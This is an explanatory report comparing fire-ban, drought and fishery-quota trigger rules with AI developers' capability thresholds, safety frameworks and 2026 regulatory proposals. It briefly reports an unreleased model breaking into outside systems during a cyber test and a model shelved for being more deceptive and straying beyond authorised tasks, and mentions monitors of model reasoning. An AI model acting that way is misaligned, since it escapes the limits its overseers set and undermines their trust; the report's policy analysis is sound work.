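# AI deployment restrictions that tighten and relax with measured risk: design lessons from fire danger, drought and fishery rules

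## How a restriction tied to an indicator works

A trigger rule restricts an activity when a measured quantity crosses a level fixed in advance, and lifts the restriction when the quantity recovers. Land agencies use such rules to ban campfires in dry weather, water suppliers to limit lawn watering in a drought, and fisheries managers to cut the permitted catch when a fish stock shrinks. Since late 2023, some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have written rules that look similar. If tests show that a new AI model has a dangerous ability, the company must have certain safeguards in place before releasing it. Land agencies and fisheries managers routinely loosen limits when conditions improve, but these AI rules mostly lack a provision for doing so.

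The Sawtooth National Forest in southern Idaho went through the whole cycle in the summer of 2025. By late July, people had started an unusually high number of wildfires, and the vegetation measured drier than normal. Rob Haddock, who coordinates fire restrictions for the area, judged conditions "well within the criteria" of the state's written plan, according to the Bureau of Land Management's *Stage 1 Fire Restrictions begin Friday* (2025). At 11:59 p.m. on July 31, three agencies imposed Stage 1 restrictions. Campers could still light fires in the metal or concrete pits at developed campgrounds and cook on gas wherever the ground was clear of brush. A wood or charcoal fire anywhere else could lead to a fine or jail.

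The restrictions were set to end on October 31, but the weather changed in September and conditions no longer met the plan's criteria. The agencies lifted the restrictions on September 18, seven weeks after they began, according to the U.S. Forest Service's *Fire managers lifting Stage 1 Fire Restrictions* (2025). Neither announcement included any readings, so a camper who wanted to check the decision had to find the numbers elsewhere.

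### The parts of a trigger rule

Every rule of this kind has an indicator, an entry level, a response, an exit level and a decision-maker, and someone eventually overrides it.

An indicator is a quantity that people measure to judge how high the risk is. Fire managers, for example, measure the moisture in grass and branches because they can't measure the chance that a campfire will escape on a given day. They can also use weather records to compute the energy release component (ERC), a US index of the heat a fire could release, which depends mainly on how dry the fuel is. A trigger is a level of the indicator, fixed in advance, at which a restriction starts (the entry level) or ends (the exit level).

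These two need not be the same number, and keeping them apart helps managers avoid bringing restrictions back shortly after lifting them. The National Interagency Fire Center's *Process for Rescinding Fire Restrictions*, a flow chart for fire managers in the Rocky Mountain region, gives this reason in a note and sets four conditions for lifting a ban. The ERC must have stood at 75% or less for the last three days, the risk of human-caused fires must be moderate or lower for the next two weeks, living plants must hold at least as much moisture as historic thresholds require, and forecasters must expect moderate to low fire conditions for a month. Managers lift the ban if all four conditions hold, consider lifting it if three hold, and otherwise change nothing.

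In June 2026 the Forest Service banned campfires in the Boundary Waters, a canoe wilderness in northern Minnesota. The ban was meant to last through the end of the month (CBS News, *Campfire burning prohibited in BWCAW starting Saturday through end of June*), but rain came and the agency lifted it on June 12, after six days (Fisher, 2026, *Forest Service lifts BWCA campfire ban*). On July 12 a new emergency order covering the whole surrounding forest made campfires in the wilderness illegal again.

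The response is what changes when the reading crosses the entry level, and it usually comes in steps. In the U.S. Forest Service's *Fire Danger Levels and Restrictions Explained*, Stage I leaves campground fire pits open, Stage II closes those too and keeps vehicles on established roads, and Stage III closes the forest to the public. Many of the rules are conditions rather than bans. For example, a logger may run a chainsaw in Stages I and II if it has an approved spark arrestor and a fire extinguisher and long-handled shovel are within reach.

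In fire management, the official who decides whether a trigger has been met keeps a lot of discretion. In Summit County, Colorado, the sheriff is also the fire warden. In August 2025, Sheriff Jaime FitzSimons told the county commissioners that the ERC had "dropped significantly" and that living plants had taken up water, according to Summit Daily's *Summit County to move back to Stage 1 fire restrictions*. FitzSimons proposed easing restrictions from Stage 2 to Stage 1, but no further until the forecast rain arrived. The sheriff also mentioned that the timing would let people have backyard barbecues over the holiday weekend. Most of the neighboring national forest stayed in Stage 2.

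An override is a decision by someone in authority not to do what the trigger calls for. The Summit County sheriff would have made one by easing the rules for the holiday while the readings were still high. Overrides are often hard to tell from ordinary judgment, because they are visible only where the rule is definite enough to disobey. The Forest Service says it enters and leaves restrictions based on several criteria and "lengthy conversations with partner jurisdictions", which allows almost any decision when conditions are near the threshold.

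### Fire, drought and fish

Fire restrictions rely on the fastest of the three measurement systems. Weather stations supply data for daily index calculations, and crews sample vegetation less often. Federal, state and local agencies each decide for their own land, so restrictions can differ between neighboring areas. They can also differ within a single forest. In the San Juan National Forest in Colorado, the lower elevations went into Stage 1 on May 22, 2026, and the high country followed three weeks later, according to the U.S. Forest Service's *Fire Restrictions expand to entire San Juan National Forest* (2026). Managers consider how many crews are available as well as how dry the land is. When Idaho went into Stage 1 across much of the state in August 2026, Andrew Hostad of the Boise National Forest explained in KIVI-TV's *Stage one fire restrictions put in place for public and state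 land* that firefighting resources nationally had been stretched for some time and any new fire would strain them further. The restrictions burden campers, outfitters and people who work in the woods, nearly all of whom would never have started a wildfire. An individual who broke the July 2026 order in Minnesota could face a fine of up to $5,000 or six months in jail, according to the U.S. Forest Service's *Superior National Forest Lifts Campfire Restrictions on Developed Recreation Sites* (2026).

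Drought plans also work in stages, but the stages change more slowly. A water supplier watches the level of a reservoir, the flow of a river or the depth of water in a well, and its plan sets a threshold for each stage. In the United States, a weekly national map called the Drought Monitor also grades drought in steps up to "exceptional". The first stage typically asks customers to save water voluntarily. Later stages limit lawn watering to certain days and forbid washing cars or filling pools, and the last stages ration water or add a surcharge for heavy use. These limits burden households and landscapers, as well as farmers where the plan covers irrigation. The supplier also loses revenue because it sells less water, while its pipes cost as much as before.

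Fishing quotas depend on an estimate of how many tonnes of spawning fish are in the sea. Government scientists produce it by feeding survey catches, reported landings and the ages of sampled fish into a population model, every year for many major stocks and less often for others. A harvest control rule, a formula that managers agreed on in advance, turns that estimate into a permitted catch or fishing rate. In one common form, boats may fish at the full target rate as long as the stock is above a trigger level, and below that level the rate falls in proportion to the stock. A stock at 60% of the trigger level gets 60% of the target rate. Because the lower rate also applies to a smaller stock, the catch falls to roughly 36% of what it would be at the trigger level. Crews, boat owners and processing plants bear the loss, but unlike most campers, they also gain if the stock recovers.

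Fishery and drought restrictions push their indicators back toward the exit level, because catching fewer fish leaves more fish and watering fewer lawns leaves more water in the reservoir. A campfire ban doesn't affect the ERC, so fire managers can only wait for rain to lower it.

### What "deployment" means for an AI model

An AI rule of this kind would restrict deployment, which can take several forms. A trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. The forms of deployment differ in who can use the model and who holds the file.

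The company's own staff, and often automated agents working for them, use the model internally before any customer sees it. At this stage the company can limit which teams have the model, which tasks it performs and which systems it can reach, and can log what it does. At the extreme, the company can decide not to run the model or even keep it. With limited access, the company lets in selected outsiders, such as testers or vetted customers. It can check who they are, restrict them to approved purposes and cap how much they use. In a public release, anyone can use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface, but the model still runs on computers the company controls. The company can train the model to refuse certain requests, screen inputs and outputs, close accounts, switch off a feature or withdraw the model.

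Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and, as Holden Karnofsky points out in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, undo the training that makes the model refuse. The developer can therefore impose restrictions only before publication, because no one can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. A rule that tightens when measured risk rises, as when a ranger closes a campground that was open last week, cannot work after that point. Karnofsky does not conclude that developers should keep all weights private, since open models bring large benefits, and some risks might justify safeguards on a company's own service without justifying the loss of those benefits.

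### If-then commitments

Karnofsky's paper explains if-then commitments. If a model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place, and must delay release or further development if they are not ready. Karnofsky worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. By the end of 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a framework along these lines.

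The paper's extended example is a model that can advise a would-be attacker, step by step, well enough to give that person a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. Karnofsky imagines an attacker with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no deep expertise. He calls this capability a tripwire. A developer whose model reaches it may deploy the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal the weights. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

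Karnofsky's proposal has most of the parts of a trigger rule. The entry level is based on the tripwire, and the indicator is the model's performance on tests. The ideal test would give novices the model and a laboratory and see whether they built the weapon, which is out of the question. Researchers could instead give the novices a harmless task of similar difficulty or, much more cheaply, ask the model questions about biology. The cheap tests are easier than building the weapon, so a model that fails them is probably safe in this respect, while one that passes may or may not be dangerous. Karnofsky therefore adds a buffer, so that the commitment takes effect when tests suggest the capability is near, before anyone has shown that the model has it.

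*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes six tripwires. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for amateurs and one for state programs. Two concern cyberattacks, one concerns much cheaper mass persuasion, and one concerns the automation of AI research. Karnofsky set a high bar for inclusion because the safeguards would be expensive and would hold up useful applications. He looked for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion.

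In the voluntary versions, the company is the decision-maker, with some role for its board and perhaps for outside auditors. Karnofsky suggests that early commitments could include an override, an "escape clause" allowing a company to stop complying if a rival that ignores such rules is close to building a more capable model.

An if-then commitment has no exit level. It holds back a release until the safeguards are good enough, and the safeguards then have to stay. It does not provide for the reading coming down again, because a finished model does not get less capable. The model's test scores can change, since better prompting or extra tools may bring out abilities that earlier testers missed, and a high score may turn out to reflect memorized answers. But those changes correct the measurement, whereas in Idaho the fire danger itself went down.

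The main difference between the fields is that fire danger ratings describe the surroundings, while most AI triggers describe one product. The same campfire can be legal in May and illegal in August because the forest around it has dried out, and the rule applies to everyone in the forest, however careful. These AI triggers bind the company that made the product. They don't account for how well hospitals and banks could withstand its misuse, or for a competitor's equally capable model.

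Karnofsky recognizes that risk depends on more than the model itself. In the first paper, he grants that tight controls on key materials and DNA synthesis could make biological weapons infeasible to produce, even for someone with an expert adviser. In the second, he leaves open the possibility that AI-assisted fraud would prompt banks to improve their defenses before the losses became too great. In both cases the risk would fall while the model stayed just as capable, and a fire manager would lift a ban in that situation. Karnofsky also concedes that if-then commitments suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up over many smaller incidents, which may be better handled by watching for trouble and reacting to it. Those incidents can be counted, for example as the number of AI-enabled attacks in a month, and the count can fall as well as rise.

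## AI rules and proposals that already contain triggers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all revised the frameworks they had published by the end of 2024. Each still promises stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain capability. Anthropic and OpenAI also describe when they might relax their commitments, and these cases mostly involve competitors who have caught up or taken fewer precautions. Neither has a provision for relaxing them because the danger has fallen.

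### The company frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists who know how to develop a new weapon. Another covers AI systems with so much access and responsibility that they could plausibly sabotage an organization's work and make a later catastrophe much more likely. The last covers AI that automates research in fields such as energy, weapons and AI itself.

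Anthropic's models would cross its research threshold if they could replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress doubled in speed for reasons that probably included automated research. If a normal year brings the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing scale, a year at double speed would bring two years' worth, or an 81-fold increase. In July the company clarified that a steady pace would not count, even if only AI tools kept it steady, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The policy sets no exit level, though one would make sense here because the pace of progress, unlike the abilities of a finished model, can fall.

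Anthropic's response to the lower weapons threshold is a set of protections called ASL-3, which includes classifiers that screen for dangerous content, exemptions for trusted users, bounties for people who find ways around the safeguards, and security controls. Anthropic promises to keep these measures "equally or more robust" over time, which rules out relaxing them.

Whether Anthropic must also hold a model back depends on its competitors. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the first version of the policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The current version promises a delay in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model past the research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay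 until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model can already make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good. The company says it may also pause in other circumstances.

A delay that ends when safeguards are ready works like Karnofsky's if-then commitment. A delay can also end because a competitor has caught up, but the risk has probably risen by then, since two companies have the dangerous model. A fire manager who followed the same rule would lift a campfire ban on learning that the next county had never imposed one. Anthropic argues that a company pausing alone would let the least careful developers set the pace and would lose its ability to do safety research. That may be correct, but the exit then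 depends on competitors' progress, so the end of a delay doesn't show that anything has become safer.

Anthropic's chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers impose anyway, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must also approve it. There is no set pass mark, since Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance in October 2024 because the best tests changed too often. It also dropped a fixed sixfold safety buffer that it could not measure with confidence. In its public log of such changes, Anthropic (2026) reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than the company would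 like.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High level, at which a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical level, at which it could create new ones. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which makes the decisions, and a board committee oversees them.

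OpenAI first reached the Critical level in the summer of 2026. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model, Astra. A model qualifies if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and had automated monitors check the model's reasoning for signs of risky behavior. It confirmed the Critical designation on September 1 in *Path to Astra*. The restrictions began 25 days before the company was sure it needed them, as Karnofsky's buffer would require.

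OpenAI had by then tightened its rules again, after an unreleased model got into outside systems during a cybersecurity test. Under one new rule, described in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), a process that sets off a security alert stops immediately if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. Though small in scope, this is the most complete trigger rule in any of the companies' practice. It specifies a reading, a deadline, a response and a way to avoid the stop, and the restriction applies if nobody acts. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored work. It also paused its largest planned training run, with no announced date for resuming, and began rewriting the framework itself.

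OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and determine that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are better than the loss of a lead because they include a check on risk, although OpenAI would carry out the check itself.

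Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in its September 2025 version, sets "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and also addresses models that might undermine human control. The company runs early-warning tests with a lower alert threshold to give itself time to prepare before a model reaches a critical level. Once a model reaches that level, staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and a corporate governance body must approve it before general release. The framework does not specify a test result that would allow the company to remove the safeguards.

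### A test result that stopped a release

On September 28, 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developer and users intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorized. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

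The case shows that a commercial developer will sometimes let a test result stop a release, to its own disadvantage. OpenAI has since acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. The case is weaker evidence for triggers in the strict sense, because the categories in the Preparedness Framework are capabilities and this model failed on behavior. But behavior is a more promising indicator for a rule that allows restrictions to be lifted, because a developer can retrain a model to deceive less and then test it again, while it can't easily make a finished model less able to write an exploit.

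On the same day, OpenAI argued for moving the checkpoint earlier in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI calls full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, an aspiration for now.

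### How well the frameworks connect readings to safeguards

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in older high-risk industries. It gave quotations and reasons for each score. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

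Part of their standard links two measurements. A company should have a "key risk indicator", such as a score on a dangerous-capability test, and a "key control indicator" that measures how well its safeguards work. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must also reach a set threshold, and the company should commit to pausing if its safeguards fall short. The company should also model how harm could come about, to show that safeguards of that strength would keep the risk below a stated maximum.

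These paired thresholds fall under the assessment's risk analysis and evaluation part, where the median company scored 17%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 39% there, the lowest such score among the four parts; the equivalent for governance was 75%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Without defining that level, a company can pair a threshold with a safeguard but cannot show that the safeguard is strong enough.

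The percentages measure what companies have written down, so a company with good practices and a vague document would score badly. The criteria come from earlier work led by one of the same researchers, and the standard is demanding for such a young field. Anthropic's score predates its February 2026 rewrite. The ceiling is harder to dismiss than the median, because it credits anything that at least one company has managed. Stelling and colleagues also found phrases such as "may consider" applied to major steps like pausing, and warned that companies that measure their risk relative to competitors could all lower their standards together. Both relaxation clauses described above would allow that.

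### Laws, and compute as a fixed trigger

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, makes a company's own rules enforceable. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, including for models they use only internally. Each violation of the framework can bring a fine of up to $1 million, or about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest of these developers. Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation.

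SB 53 lets developers set their own capability triggers and does not forbid any release. A developer can rewrite a trigger it finds inconvenient if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. In practice, this is how a restriction under SB 53 ends, and it requires no measurement of risk.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Developers of such models can show compliance by signing the EU Code of Practice and sending the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the Code's requirements. The Code requires them to define risk tiers in measurable terms and decide in advance what would make a risk acceptable. If a risk is unacceptable, they must take measures before going ahead, which can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. A developer may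 lift the restrictions and resume once the risk meets the criteria again, but each company writes its own criteria. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for legal compliance, contains tiers for cyber offense, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

The Act also lets developers seek the removal of a systemic-risk designation. The European Commission can make this designation on grounds other than compute, and under Article 52 the developer may ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and objective reasons. This combines a minimum holding period with a review of new evidence, and few other AI rules have either.

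Compute is an attractive trigger because a developer can calculate it before training starts and an outsider can check the arithmetic, but it is a poor measure of danger. The total for a finished model never goes down, so a rule that relied on compute alone could never relax. Such a rule could also miss a dangerous model that a developer trained more efficiently, as Anthropic (2026) concedes in *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework*, its June proposal to governments. Lawmakers have mostly avoided these problems by using compute only to decide who must follow the rules, much as the boundary of a national forest determines where a campfire order applies but not when it begins.

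### The proposals of 2026

Anthropic's June framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A government agency could act on any of four violations. Three are procedural: a missing report, an evaluator who is unqualified or has a conflict of interest, and an evaluator who had too little time or access. The fourth is a finding, by the developer or the evaluator, that a model as deployed poses a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards working. The agency could fine the developer or bar it from deploying more models until it corrects the violation. In extreme cases, it could restrict models that customers already use.

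This proposal is clearer than most about how a restriction ends. Under one of its options, the agency would have to ask a court for any remedy, and an emergency restriction would lapse after a set period unless the court upheld it. That default favors the developer, whereas the default in OpenAI's 30-minute rule favors caution. Another option would let the agency act only on listed violations, not on its own view of the risk, so a persuasive but mistaken evaluator could keep a dangerous model on the market.

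Anthropic followed this in October with a draft bill that reportedly sets a minimum harm threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. SB 53 uses the same figures to define catastrophic risk. The $1 billion figure is far below the $10 billion to $100 billion that Karnofsky had in mind for his tripwires, so the bill would cover harms that if-then commitments originally left out. California's November report proposed stronger powers for the state, including an emergency shutdown and a cap on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

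*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also focuses mainly on that process. In it, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes legislation with five elements: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and government involvement in the pace of development, with power to block risky training. The speed limit would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes stopping or pausing AI development altogether. Anthropic has begun to follow parts of the plan voluntarily, including by delaying its own next model.

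The wait begins when a model is judged to be capable enough, and it ends after 90 days whether or not anyone has shown that the model is safe. Showing that it is safe on day 10 would not allow earlier use. Evaluators would have time to look for problems, but if they found one late, the government would need its separate blocking power to extend the delay.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 30, proposes limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The company wants the limits to evolve, with proof of sufficient safeguards at each successive capability threshold. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, notes that OpenAI refers to perplexity, a statistic for how well a model predicts text, as a way of measuring progress. Perplexity is easy to compute, but it doesn't measure whether anyone has adequate safeguards. Downes considers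 the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

The proposal closest to a fishery rule comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Its paper *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) offers the US government four options. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving frontier models. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power for inference, that is, running existing models for customers.

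The next option would require companies to use minimum shares of their computing power for two purposes, for example 70% for serving outside customers and 25% for safety research, with nearly all the code and results made public. This would leave at most 5% for private research. The government would measure the capability of the best models, for example with an index that combines many benchmarks, and adjust the minimums in response. If capability were rising too fast, the 70% minimum could be raised to 80%, and if progress slowed, it could be lowered again.

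Like a fishing quota, this restriction would affect the indicator it depends on, because less computing power for research should slow progress. But measured AI capability will hardly ever decline, whereas a depleted fish stock can return to its old size, so a workable level for lifting the restriction would have to refer to the rate of improvement. The government would also decide how far the minimums move for a given reading, whereas a harvest control rule would fix this in advance.

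As an alternative to the minimums, Lifland and colleagues suggest limiting which models a company may use to automate AI research, perhaps to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. Like Amodei's wait, this restriction expires with time, but it lasts at least three times as long. Their last option is to have independent assessors enforce a maximum level of risk, such as less than 1% existential risk per month. A company that stayed at that limit for a year would accumulate a risk of about 11%. Lifland and colleagues think this option would be the best one if a government carried it out well, but they warn that it offers less protection against an incompetent or malicious government because risk assessment is subjective.

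### Too late, or too convenient for the leaders

Some critics believe the triggers come too late or bind too little. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objects to the theory behind Anthropic's approach, that a leading company can pull others toward better practices. He finds even Anthropic's own standard "woefully inadequate" and argues that the company also encourages a race to superintelligence. The review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a narrower criticism of the 2025 text. It raises concerns about where OpenAI put its thresholds, especially for cybersecurity, and adds that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it must be that a safeguard works.

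The events of 2026 support part of this criticism. OpenAI's High level requires safeguards before release, but the model that got into outside systems that summer was still in testing, so a trigger at release could not have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI conceded this with its later rules for internal work and its call for safety documentation during training.

Critics on the other side see the rules as a way for the leading companies to protect themselves. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The suspicion is reasonable, but it fits the evaluator requirement better than the speed limit. Anthropic already works with embedded evaluators, so a law requiring them would cost its competitors more. The speed limit, a wait before using a much stronger model, would fall hardest on whichever company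 was ahead. A company that wanted regulation to protect it would normally also ask Congress to override stricter state laws and to protect companies that comply from lawsuits, but Mowshowitz quotes Amodei rejecting both. The June proposal also exempts small developers, who would suffer most from fixed compliance costs.

The table sets out the rules and the more detailed proposals part by part.

| Rule or proposal | Indicator | Entry level | Response | Who decides | How the restriction ends |
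|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, scaling policy | Model capabilities; pace of AI progress | Four described thresholds | Stronger safeguards; delay in two situations | Chief executive and scaling officer, sometimes also board and trust | Safeguards: no exit. Delay: strong safety argument, precautions that match competitors', or loss of the lead |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Model capabilities | High or Critical | Safeguards before release, or during development too | Leadership, on an internal group's advice | Possible adjustment if a competitor releases without comparable safeguards |
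| Google DeepMind, safety framework | Early-warning tests | Alert threshold, then critical level | Preparation, then a safety case | Corporate governance body | No exit level |
| SB 53 | Training compute and revenue | 10<sup>26</sup> operations; $500 million for the heaviest duties | Publish a framework and follow it | Company writes the rules, state enforces them | Company revises its framework and explains why |
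| EU AI Act and Code | Training compute; company's own risk tiers | 10<sup>25</sup> operations; unacceptable risk | Risk management; restriction or withdrawal | Company and European regulators | Risk becomes acceptable again; reassessment of some designations after six months |
| Anthropic, June framework | Reports and outside evaluations | Any of four violations | Fines; ban on further deployment | Agency, possibly through a court | Developer corrects the violation; emergency orders could lapse |
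| Amodei, speed limit | Model capability | A much stronger model | Wait before using it to build the next one | Government, under new legislation | 60 to 90 days pass |
| Lifland and colleagues, compute minimums | Capability index | Minimums apply from the start | 70% of compute to customers, 25% to open safety research | Government, with auditors | Government adjusts the minimums to measured capability |
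| Lifland and colleagues, research cap | Age of the model | Less than about nine months since training | No use in automating AI research | Government | Model reaches the required age |
| Lifland and colleagues, risk limit | Assessed risk | For example, 1% existential risk per month | Company must reduce its risk | Government, with independent assessors | Assessed risk falls below the limit |

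## How well fire, drought and fish stock indices measure risk

Every rule in the table depends on an indicator and can be no better than that indicator. Fire, drought and fishery managers have spent decades testing how well their indicators work. For their purposes, an index is valid if it passes three tests. It must track the harm, with higher readings before bad outcomes than before uneventful ones. It must keep doing so when the climate, the technology or people's behavior changes. And managers must be able to read it early enough to act. A count of burned houses tracks the harm perfectly but fails this third test because it is available only after the houses have burned.

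### What goes into the ERC

The ERC, the index behind many US campfire bans, is calculated from hourly records of temperature, humidity, rain, wind and sunlight at more than 2,200 automatic weather stations. A model uses these records to estimate how much moisture six kinds of fuel hold: living grasses, living shrubs, and dead wood in four sizes. Size matters because twigs thinner than 6 mm can dry out within a day, while logs thicker than 76 mm change mainly from week to week. A "fuel model" describing the local vegetation then determines how much each kind of fuel counts (Jolly, Freeborn and colleagues, 2024, *Modernizing the US National Fire Danger Rating System (version 4)*). The result represents the heat that each square foot of ground would release at the front of a new fire. An ERC of 24 means twice as much potential heat as 12, according to the US Forest Service's *Energy Release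 Component*.

The US Forest Service's *Energy Release Component (ERC) Fact Sheet* explains that the ERC calculation leaves out wind and that each day's value takes account of the past seven days. The ERC therefore moves slowly, which suits a restriction meant to last for weeks. But it can't distinguish a calm afternoon from one windy enough to carry a campfire's embers into the trees. Another US index, the burning index, includes wind, and Jolly, Freeborn and colleagues (2019) combined it with the ERC to forecast extreme danger.

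Because the ERC changes slowly, it can be late to show that risk has fallen, even where it is timely as risk rises. The US Forest Service's *Fire Restrictions and Closures Toolbox* (2003), written for Arizona and New Mexico, recommends the index for imposing restrictions because the land there dries gradually. It cautions that the index may work less well for lifting them because the summer monsoon usually ends the danger quickly.

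An ERC reading is also hard to interpret without knowing the location and the version of the rating system. In the 2003 guide, the 90th percentile was an ERC of 71 for the Kaibab National Forest in Arizona and 95 for the neighboring Prescott National Forest. Charts in *Evaluating the Model* (2020), a guide from the National Wildfire Coordinating Group (NWCG), show that the 2016 revision of the rating system gives lower ERC values than the 1978 version. An agency that switched to the 2016 version but kept its old threshold would unintentionally restrict campfires less often.

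Until recently, staff also had to enter a code for cloud cover every day and the date when plants turned green each spring. Jolly and colleagues describe these entries as costly and often subjective, and when nobody made them, managers got no fire danger estimate. The latest version of the system measures sunlight instead and runs automatically.

### How well the US indices predict fires

To test that version, Jolly and colleagues compared its daily values with fire records from six national forests. The score was the chance that a randomly chosen fire day has a higher reading than a randomly chosen day without a fire. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect index would score 1. Scores ranged from 0.647 to 0.915 across tests on days with any wildfire and days when a large fire started. At the lowest score, the index puts the two days in the wrong order about 35% of the time. The new version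 predicted fire days at least as well as the 1978 one in 92% of the cases.

Part of the error is unavoidable because even a very dry forest won't burn without an ignition source, such as lightning or a smoldering campfire, and the ERC doesn't measure these. Walding and Williams, in *A comparison of the US National Fire Danger Rating System (NFDRS)*, found that the number of fires nationwide peaked at middling to low index values. This may be partly because middling days are much more common than extreme ones. The final size of fires, however, rose steadily with every index they examined. The indices matched fire activity less closely in the South and East than in the Northwest, the northern Rockies, the Great Basin and northern California.

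For a campfire ban, predicting the size of fires is probably more useful than predicting their number. A ban exists to prevent campfires that escape and can't be stopped, so an index that identifies the days when this is likely serves that purpose even if many small fires start on other days. It would be less useful to an official deciding how many crews to send out for small fires.

### Australia's McArthur index

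In the 1950s and 1960s the Australian forester Alan McArthur studied how fires behaved in eucalypt forest and grassland and turned the results into slide rules that firefighters could carry. The forest version brought together more than 800 experimental fires and wildfires, according to CSIRO's *Mk5 forest fire danger meter*, a page from Australia's national science agency. Noble, Bary and Gill (1980), in *McArthur's fire-danger meters expressed as equations*, later fitted a formula to it so that computers could do the work:

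F = 2 · exp(−0.45 + 0.987 ln D − 0.0345 H + 0.0338 T + 0.0234 V)

F is the Forest Fire Danger Index. D is a drought factor from 0 to 10 that depends on how dry the soil is, how much rain last fell and how many days have passed since then. H is the relative humidity in percent, T is the temperature in degrees Celsius, and V is the average wind speed in kilometers per hour, 10 meters above open ground.

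On a day with a drought factor of 10, 10% humidity, a temperature of 40 °C and a wind of 50 km/h, the terms inside the brackets are −0.45, 2.27, −0.345, 1.352 and 1.17, which add up to about 4. The exponential of 4 is about 54.6, and doubling it gives an index of 109. McArthur intended 100 to represent the worst summer conditions he could imagine.

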